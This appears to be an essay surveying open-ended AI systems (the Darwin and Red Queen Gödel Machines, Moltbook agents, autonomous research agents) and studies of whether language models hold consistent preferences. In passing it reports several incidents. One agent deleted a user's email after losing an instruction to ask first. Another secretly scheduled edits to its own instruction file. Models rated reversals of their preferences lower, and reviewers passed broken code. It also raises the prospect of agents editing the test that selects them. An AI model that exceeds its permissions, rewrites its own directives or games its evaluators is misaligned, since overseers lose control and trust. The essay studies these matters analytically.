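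On olympiad problems, the best prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed pipeline. Without the new system's own grader on the panel, the prover averaged 4.03 and the pipeline 4.08. The pipeline also earned full marks more often.

The coding results are the hardest to interpret. On the 28 held-out tasks in DeepSWE, a test made up of long software tasks, the new system's coder solved 82.1 per cent and the fixed-evaluator coder solved 75.0 per cent, or 23 tasks against 21 if each coder tried each task once. The researchers credit an evolving code reviewer, which marked the coder's work alongside the ordinary tests. But according to their records, every reviewer before the last one accepted nearly all the code it saw, whether or not it worked. The winning coder appeared after only three of the eleven changes of reviewer, so the reviewers' marks can hardly have guided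 the search to it. Improving the reviewer may have helped in another way, because 83 per cent of the accepted code changes either changed both roles or affected code that both used.

Iacob and colleagues also tested a scheduled change, rather than one driven by a contest between evaluators. Agents wrote reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk, and the search added obstacles after 20 and 50 tests. In all five searches, the best agent could then write a reward function that taught the robot to jump, compared with three of five searches without the obstacles.

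The system has a constant objective for its reviewers as long as it scores them only on the anchor, but it has no constant objective for its writers. The paper proves that the search has a fixed utility between checkpoints, but states that the objective for task agents changes with every replacement. It therefore names a best writer only for each interval and uses outside reviewers to compare writers from different intervals.

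### Intelligence that revises its own goals

Some researchers would find even a changing reviewer too restrictive if the anchor stays fixed. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. They argue that defining a goal means defining a problem, and that general intelligence begins earlier, when an agent works out which problems to solve. In their view, a universal goal wouldn't help, because anything an agent did to achieve one part of it would work against another part.

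In their view, values emerge together with the agent that holds them. They compare this to a market in which buyers and sellers first negotiate many prices for the same good, and a common price forms as information spreads. They also reject the idea that every living system starts with the goal of preserving itself, because a value given in advance limits exploration once the agent has achieved it.

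In *Open-Ended Motivations*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel develops this view for AI design. He wants a system to store its reward function as part of its knowledge, so that it can revise the function as it revises its other ideas. Calculating an expected reward would then be one tool among several. He thinks an observer could often identify such a system's goals in hindsight but could not generally predict what they would be after the system transformed itself.

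In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues try to prove that a system with a fixed purpose can improve only so far. The purpose determines which data count as relevant. They assume that more relevant data never makes the best achievable performance worse and that performance has an upper limit. Performance must then level off, and they argue that the system can make further progress only by changing what it counts as relevant.

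Hegelich and colleagues' argument establishes less than they claim. The insatiable bandit has a fixed reward with no upper limit, which breaks their second assumption. Its bounded version satisfies the assumption, but the agent still needs new information forever to get closer to the limit. Their assumptions also don't imply their claim that any growing body of experience comes within a given distance ε of the best possible performance after finitely many steps. A program that studies more and more oak chairs may level off far below what it could have achieved by looking at other woods, in which case it would never reach the point at which their system looks for a new purpose.

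### Whether a rule for changing goals is a goal

One can reply that a fixed rule for revising goals is itself a goal, so a system that follows such a rule has had a constant goal all along. The proposals give this reply some support. The system that Hegelich and colleagues describe has a built-in directive to construct a new purpose whenever it gets close enough to the limit of the old one. Goertzel gives each of his systems a standing top-level goal of remaining a distinct individual while growing into something broader that the present self couldn't comprehend.

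But this reply is too easy if any rule counts as a goal. Any behaviour fits some utility function over histories, so any series of changes in goals also fits some fixed goal. A heating controller follows the unchanging laws of chemistry as it rusts, but we wouldn't say that rusting is its goal.

To help separate the cases, we can let a program pay a small fee to cancel a revision of its goal just before it happens. Suppose a program draws one of ten chair styles at random every January and values all future years by its current style. This year's style is hanging chairs, so a year of hanging chairs is worth 10 to it and a year of any other style is worth 0. Cancelling the next draw guarantees 10 for next year, while allowing it gives an expected value of 1, so the program would pay up to 9 to cancel. It follows the rule of redrawing each year only because it can't escape it, so the rule is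 its goal in name only.

Suppose another program values the total amount it learns. It has at most 1 bit left to learn from hanging chairs and expects to learn 20 bits from knitted ones. This program would refuse to cancel the change and would pay to prevent anyone else from cancelling it. Learning is its goal, and the styles are means to it, much as heating and cooling are both means of reaching 20 degrees. Here the reply is more than verbal, because we can use it to predict how the program will respond the first time someone makes it an offer.

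A third program might also choose each year's style by lottery, but value each year by that year's style. It would have no reason to cancel the lottery, but if it were better at drawing stools than hanging chairs, it would have a reason to rig the lottery in favour of stools, like the planner that trained its editor. Its goal would be to do well by whatever standard applied at the time, and the lottery would again be only something it had to deal with.

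Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, resembles the program that values learning. Hegelich and colleagues report that the machine may change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. They consider this a limitation because the original goal still governs every later change. Their own rule determines which new purposes are admissible and requires at least two of them, but it doesn't determine which one the system adopts. The system therefore has a reason to leave an exhausted purpose but no complete ranking of the alternatives.

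Goertzel argues that a system with his standing goal would not turn the universe into paperclips, because doing so would destroy the system. This prediction follows from the part of the goal that never changes, not from the system's freedom to revise the rest. He also believes that the two halves of the goal contradict each other, since a radical change can end the individual that undergoes it. An engineer could weight the two halves and rank the options, as people do with a chair's comfort and looks, but Goertzel objects to building such calculations permanently into a system.

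We learn less about the Red Queen Gödel Machine from the offer to cancel a revision. Its rule for replacing reviewers is a goal of the engineers, who kept the meta-agent from editing the scoring code. The experiments don't show whether the meta-agent would keep the rule if allowed to edit it.

Weinbaum and Veitas don't think a rule of revision has to come first. They hold that even the tendency to form lasting patterns comes from the process that produces agents. We could still describe that process by fixed laws, but those laws wouldn't identify which changes an agent would make sacrifices to prevent. That would depend on the values the agent had formed so far, and could change as those values changed.

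## What open-ended systems built so far pursue

Weinbaum and Veitas distinguish the process that produces agents from the values those agents form. The same distinction matters for working systems because they usually have several layers, and an objective can be present in one layer and absent from the others.

### The process, the agent and the model

Suppose an engineer builds the chair designer in layers. The outer layer is a search process that keeps a collection of drawing programs, copies some of them with changes, and favours the ones whose chairs differ most from earlier chairs. Each drawing program is an agent that follows an instruction such as "draw a chair that a café would buy" by calling a language model that some company trained on text. Only the search process scores novelty, so an agent run alone might draw much the same café chair every day without detecting the repetition.

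The robots in novelty search had no access to the archive, so they couldn't have preferred new places to old ones.

The opposite can also happen. A publisher who keeps the best-selling writers and has no interest in novelty may still end up employing writers who hate repeating themselves.

Biological evolution is the usual comparison. In Sheth and colleagues' version, evolution optimises inclusive fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves through its own offspring and those of its relatives. People like sugar because a taste for it helped their ancestors survive, but they don't value inclusive fitness for its own sake.

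Human evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce agents that pursue another, but it is a weak guide to how often this will happen in AI. Nobody wrote down inclusive fitness as a target, whereas an engineer's scoring rule is code that people can read. Our ancestors also had no way to learn about fitness, while an engineer can put the objective in an agent's instructions or show the agent its test results. Finally, human motives came from the selection process itself. In several of the systems below, the search changes the tools and procedures a model uses but never its weights, so any dispositions the model has come from earlier training for other purposes.

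Evolution is also an odd model for novelty-seeking, because a giraffe doesn't leave more offspring merely by being unlike earlier giraffes. A process can produce many novel outputs even though neither it nor the agents in it aim at novelty.

### A programmer that rewrites itself

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system whose artefacts are coding agents. This system replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests on programming tasks. It starts with a single agent, a short program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The model stays frozen throughout. Each of the 80 rounds then works like this:

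1. The process picks a parent from an archive of agents. An agent's chance of being the parent rises roughly in proportion to its test score, and falls in proportion to the number of working offspring it already has.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature, and writes that feature into its code to make a new agent.
3. The process tests the new agent on software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. It begins with ten problems and moves on to larger sets, up to 200, only if the agent does well enough.
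4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, whatever its score.

Taken literally, the rule for choosing parents gives an agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has five offspring a weight of 50/5 = 10. An agent that solves 30 per cent and has two offspring gets 30/2 = 15, so the process is more likely to pick the weaker agent. Dividing by the number of offspring is the only part of the method that resembles a preference for novelty, and it ignores how the offspring differ, so five nearly identical offspring reduce a parent's chances as much as five very different ones.

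The best agent solved 50 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Two reduced versions of the system did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. The other had no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made every later improvement harder. The archive helped because the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors included agents from rounds 4 and 56 that scored below their own parents.

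The improvements transferred to another model and another test. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9 per cent of the Polyglot tasks, about twice the first agent's score.

The process's objective is therefore a high score on a fixed set of tasks. If an agent solved all of them, the process could keep producing new agents, but none could score higher. Each agent has a narrower aim, which is to build the feature or solve the software problem described in the request it receives. The code that chooses parents and maintains the archive lies outside the agents, and they can't change it. An agent used outside the system to fix a bank's software would presumably do so without trying to produce a successor.

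Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that having a single objective constrains the system, and suggest letting the tasks evolve too, as a truly open-ended process would. They also warn that changes that raise a benchmark score may introduce faults the benchmark doesn't measure. A later design, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, is still guided by a defined quantity, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a measure of the productivity of a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants.

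### An agent that sets its own tasks

An agent that is itself open-ended would have to choose what to do next. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, the ability to invent a task, solve it by writing and running code, and save notes to a file that it could read in later runs. They instructed it to be curious, explore the files around it and record its progress. They did not select among agents or use a score that rewarded novel tasks.

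When no user gave it requests, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a prime number checker, a converter between Celsius and Fahrenheit, a palindrome checker, and several programs that test whether a number is a perfect square or a perfect number. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these exercises are common in the data used to train such models. The agent solved its tasks very well but often repeated them. Sometimes it did not record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result but not the task, and then set itself the same task in the next run. When told to explore, it often got stuck rereading the same files.

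Two observations help explain the repetition. The agent's tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to save each task along with its actions and their results. When a user told it to prefer more novel tasks, it adjusted its choice in the next run, but it didn't save the advice and soon lost it. The agent may have a steady preference for novelty and an unreliable memory, like the chair program that had lost its record of Monday's display. But an agent with no preference for novelty, which writes whatever task its training makes most likely, would also repeat itself less when its notes listed the tasks it had already done. The study reports no counts or comparison runs that could separate these explanations. The model also has only about four billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

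### Novelty among the agents of Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another, provides much more data. A human owner sets up each agent and can give it instructions and material. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected about 13.5 million posts and comments from the first half of 2026 and analysed 30,076 agents that had been active on a regular schedule.

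They turned each text into an embedding and compared texts by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. They measured an agent's variety as the average distance between pairs of its texts from the same week, and its distinctiveness as the average distance from each of its texts to the five nearest texts by other agents that week. The distinctiveness measure is the novelty-search score with k = 5, except that it ignores the agent's own earlier texts. An agent can therefore score well on distinctiveness even if it posts the same unusual thought every day.

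For comparison, the researchers applied the same measures to people on Reddit. The figures below cover the agents and people they could follow for eight weeks.

| | Moltbook agents | Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between one author's texts in a week | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Average distance to the nearest texts by other authors | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Two unrelated Reddit posts by different people are about 0.89 apart. The agents were thus much more repetitive than people from the start. Over the first four weeks, variety within an agent fell by a further 0.013 a week on average, while Reddit users showed no such decline. Lai and colleagues call this semantic collapse, a strong term given that the loss between the first week and the fourth was about 0.04 and the gap between agents and people is 0.30. Distinctiveness fell by only 0.0024 a week, and when they compared agents of different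 ages in the same week, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out no decline. Among agents that they could follow for at least four weeks, 65 per cent became less varied and 45 per cent less distinctive.

More distinctive agents tended to receive more replies relative to what was usual for their community, with a rank correlation of 0.33. Agents trying to attract replies would therefore have had a reason to become more distinctive, but nothing in the study indicates that replies were used as a training signal.

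About one agent in eight ranked in the top fifth for both variety and distinctiveness. To find out why, the researchers interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Asked to choose up to three qualities by which they judged their agent, 69 per cent of owners with more varied agents chose originality, compared with 39 per cent of those with less varied ones. Both groups noticed repetition, and they changed their agents' set-up about equally often. But among those who had made a change, 39 per cent of owners with more varied agents had most recently altered the model settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 6 per cent of the others, who more often adjusted the agent's stored memory.

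One owner set his agent to discuss the affordability of food, then added finance to its topics when its responses became repetitive. Another talked with his agent about books and personal experience instead of giving it a narrow task, and called this giving it "a library card". A third advised other owners to supply material that isn't about AI, so that agents don't just write about agents for other agents.

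In these cases the preference for novelty belonged to the owner, a person outside the system, who noticed the repetition, disliked it and changed the inputs. The evidence is suggestive, not conclusive. Lai and colleagues chose the interviewees by their agents' measured novelty and didn't assign practices to owners at random. Moltbook doesn't record whether owners drafted posts themselves, and a narrow task reduces variety whatever its owner values. The owners' efforts may also have helped others. Agents wrote slightly more varied posts in weeks when more novel agents were active in their community, but a shared topic could explain that too.

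### Six days on an open research question

The Moltbook agents mostly had no task they could fail at. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a demanding one. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to write a paper on each that would be good enough for a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for calling the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

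The agents did all the engineering, but both papers failed, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers marked originality separately, giving the papers 3 and 2 out of 4.

The agents settled on an approach very early. In the persona project, the agent planned to compare three methods over 42 hours of exploration, but it tried one, saw some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. In the other project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, mostly after small experiments on artificial data. It spent its remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. One of the original authors observed that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

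Over fifteen rounds, an AI reviewer that was given only the finished paper never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They could have started again with a fresh copy of the model that had no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. Both runs ended with more than half of the credit unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. That agent also failed to produce an original contribution, but by exploring too much rather than settling too early. It spent most of its credit trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly, and the credit ran out in just over two days.

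The agents' behaviour doesn't show that they wanted to finish rather than to discover something. An agent that wanted a discovery but judged evidence badly could have behaved the same way, as could one that had lost track of its instructions during a long run. The set-up also required a paper, with no option to give up, which may have pushed the second agent towards a negative result. The researchers disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into early conclusions. In their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they call the findings tentative and say they would like to work with people who don't share their scepticism about runaway self-improvement.

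### Whether language models have consistent preferences

All these systems rely mainly on a language model, which may have consistent preferences of its own. To test for such preferences, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question several times and in both orders, because answers varied, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

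They then looked for utilities that fitted the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the better outcome wins 84 per cent of the time.

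Such utilities fitted larger models better. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce one in a quarter of them. The value that larger models placed on a lottery was also closer to the average value of its prizes, which is the value the expected-utility formula gives. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time.

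Mazeika and colleagues also ran a test similar to the earlier one of whether a program would give something up to cancel a change in its goal. They added outcomes in which the model's preference between two things would later reverse. Larger models tended to rate a reversal lower when they held the current preference more strongly. The researchers note that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

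Later studies dispute how consistent language models' preferences are. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a stricter test than checking for cycles. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time. If it has one ranking and the same random noise affects every option, it must choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. A model that did so only 60 per cent of the time would fail the test, even though its majority choices contain no cycle. The study found significant failures in every model and dataset it tested.

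This rules out a single ranking with equal noise. It may not rule out the utilities in the earlier study, because that study's formula lets some outcomes vary more than others. Suppose A always has utility 2, B always has utility 1, and C varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 10. Then A beats B every time but beats C only 58 per cent of the time. This fails the strict test even though A, B and C have fixed average utilities.

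Other inconsistencies depend on how researchers ask. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had models estimate what a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $80 for one chair and $50 for another, then $30 should make up for swapping the better chair for the worse one. The models' answers to such questions were too inconsistent for any one utility function to summarise, though the models were judging someone else's preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models respond consistently to the economic content of a choice, but are also sensitive to where an option appears and which other options are offered. A chair designer with this sensitivity might rate a folding chair lower merely because it had moved down the list.

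Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the ranking procedure with seven models and could predict 94 per cent of the choices they had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate texts. The instructions promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Sometimes this outcome was high in the model's ranking, and sometimes it was low. Other AI models, judging the work without seeing the promise, preferred the work done for the high-ranking outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

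Work produced in response to a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models could have done better. Their work got worse when the promised outcome was harmful, which shows they didn't simply ignore the promises. But the rankings from the forced choices didn't act as incentives. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that such rankings shouldn't count as evidence of motives that carry over to other situations.

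*The Hot Mess of AI* measures consistency in a different way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A heating controller set to 20 degrees that always reaches 22 has a squared error of 4, all from bias. One that reaches 18 and 22 equally often has the same average squared error, all from variance. The researchers call the share due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first controller and 1 for the second.

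Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. This held even when they compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the trend was noisy and, if anything, reversed. The researchers expect failures of capable AI on long tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

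Their measure does not test the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because a model that reliably followed a cyclic ranking would violate them and still have low variance. The measure also requires a correct answer, and an open-ended task may not have one. Someone who asks a chair designer for a design ten times may want ten different chairs.

None of these studies tests preferences over novelty itself. The outcomes in the ranking experiments are mostly states of the world, and the experiments did not test whether a second folding chair is worth less after a first. A direct test would vary the history while keeping the options the same and shuffling their order. The researcher would choose a short rule in advance, such as the rule about designs that have been off display for two days, and measure how well it predicts the model's choices. The instructions would have to omit any request for novelty,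 because otherwise the test might measure only how well the model follows them.

### What fixed objectives leave open

Sheth and colleagues hold that open-ended AI doesn't optimise any fixed, explicitly specified objective. If so, making it safe can't mean matching its behaviour to a stated goal. Designers would have to ask which values the process itself favours, and whether the agents acquire other drives. A safety check could also expire, because outputs that are acceptable today say little about stranger ones that come later. Here is what steers each of the systems described above:

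| System | What selects or steers | What the agent has to do | Whether anything rewards novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scores on a fixed benchmark, adjusted for the number of offspring | Add a feature to its own code, or solve a software problem | No |
| The self-tasking agent of Nachkov and colleagues | Instructions, and occasional advice from a user | Set itself a task and solve it | Only the user's advice |
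| Moltbook agents | Their owners | Whatever the owner has set up | Some owners do, and distinctive agents get more replies |
| The research agents of Kirgis and colleagues | Instructions and AI reviews | Write a paper fit for a leading conference | Originality is one of several marks |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's process has the kind of fixed objective that Sheth and colleagues say is missing, so their claim doesn't fit it. The claim also doesn't fit some of their own examples. FunSearch needed about a million attempts to find a useful new method for packing items into bins, a problem where the number of bins is an obvious fixed measure. In another example, an agent began deleting a user's email after it lost an earlier instruction to ask first. The agent had lost a constraint but was still pursuing its task.

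Their claim fits better where an agent can alter its own instructions. They cite a report of an agent that scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing how it should behave. Its owner noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. Such an agent need not keep the same objective from one week to the next. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which replaces its reviewers, the writers' objectives also change.

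A fixed objective also does not make the specific outputs of the process predictable. Someone who knew the benchmark could predict that the Darwin Gödel Machine would favour agents with higher scores, but not what code the eightieth agent would contain. The concern that safety checks become outdated therefore still applies, even where the claim about objectives is wrong.

Sheth and colleagues, citing Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues (2020), also describe a tension between creativity and control. An open-ended search can reach solutions that nobody could have specified, but the same freedom makes it hard to steer, and guidance that suited an early stage may stop working as the system and its surroundings change. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that this freedom helps, since removing every agent that scored below its parent would have cut off the lineage that led to the best one.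 But that rule would have controlled quality, whereas the sandbox and time limits that Zhang and colleagues imposed for safety still let the archive keep weak agents.

On Moltbook, the owners of varied agents intervened about as often as other owners, and their interventions often gave the agent more to draw on. In those cases, control and creativity occurred together. The research agents showed little of either, since they ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and then explored too little.

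The objective of the process could become harder to identify in newer designs. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the systems Gödel Agent and Hyperagents allow the procedure for making modifications to be modified too. The process still has a fixed objective if engineers control the test that decides which versions survive, even if the agents rewrite everything else. But if the agents can also edit the test, no one can tell from its current wording what the process will select for later.
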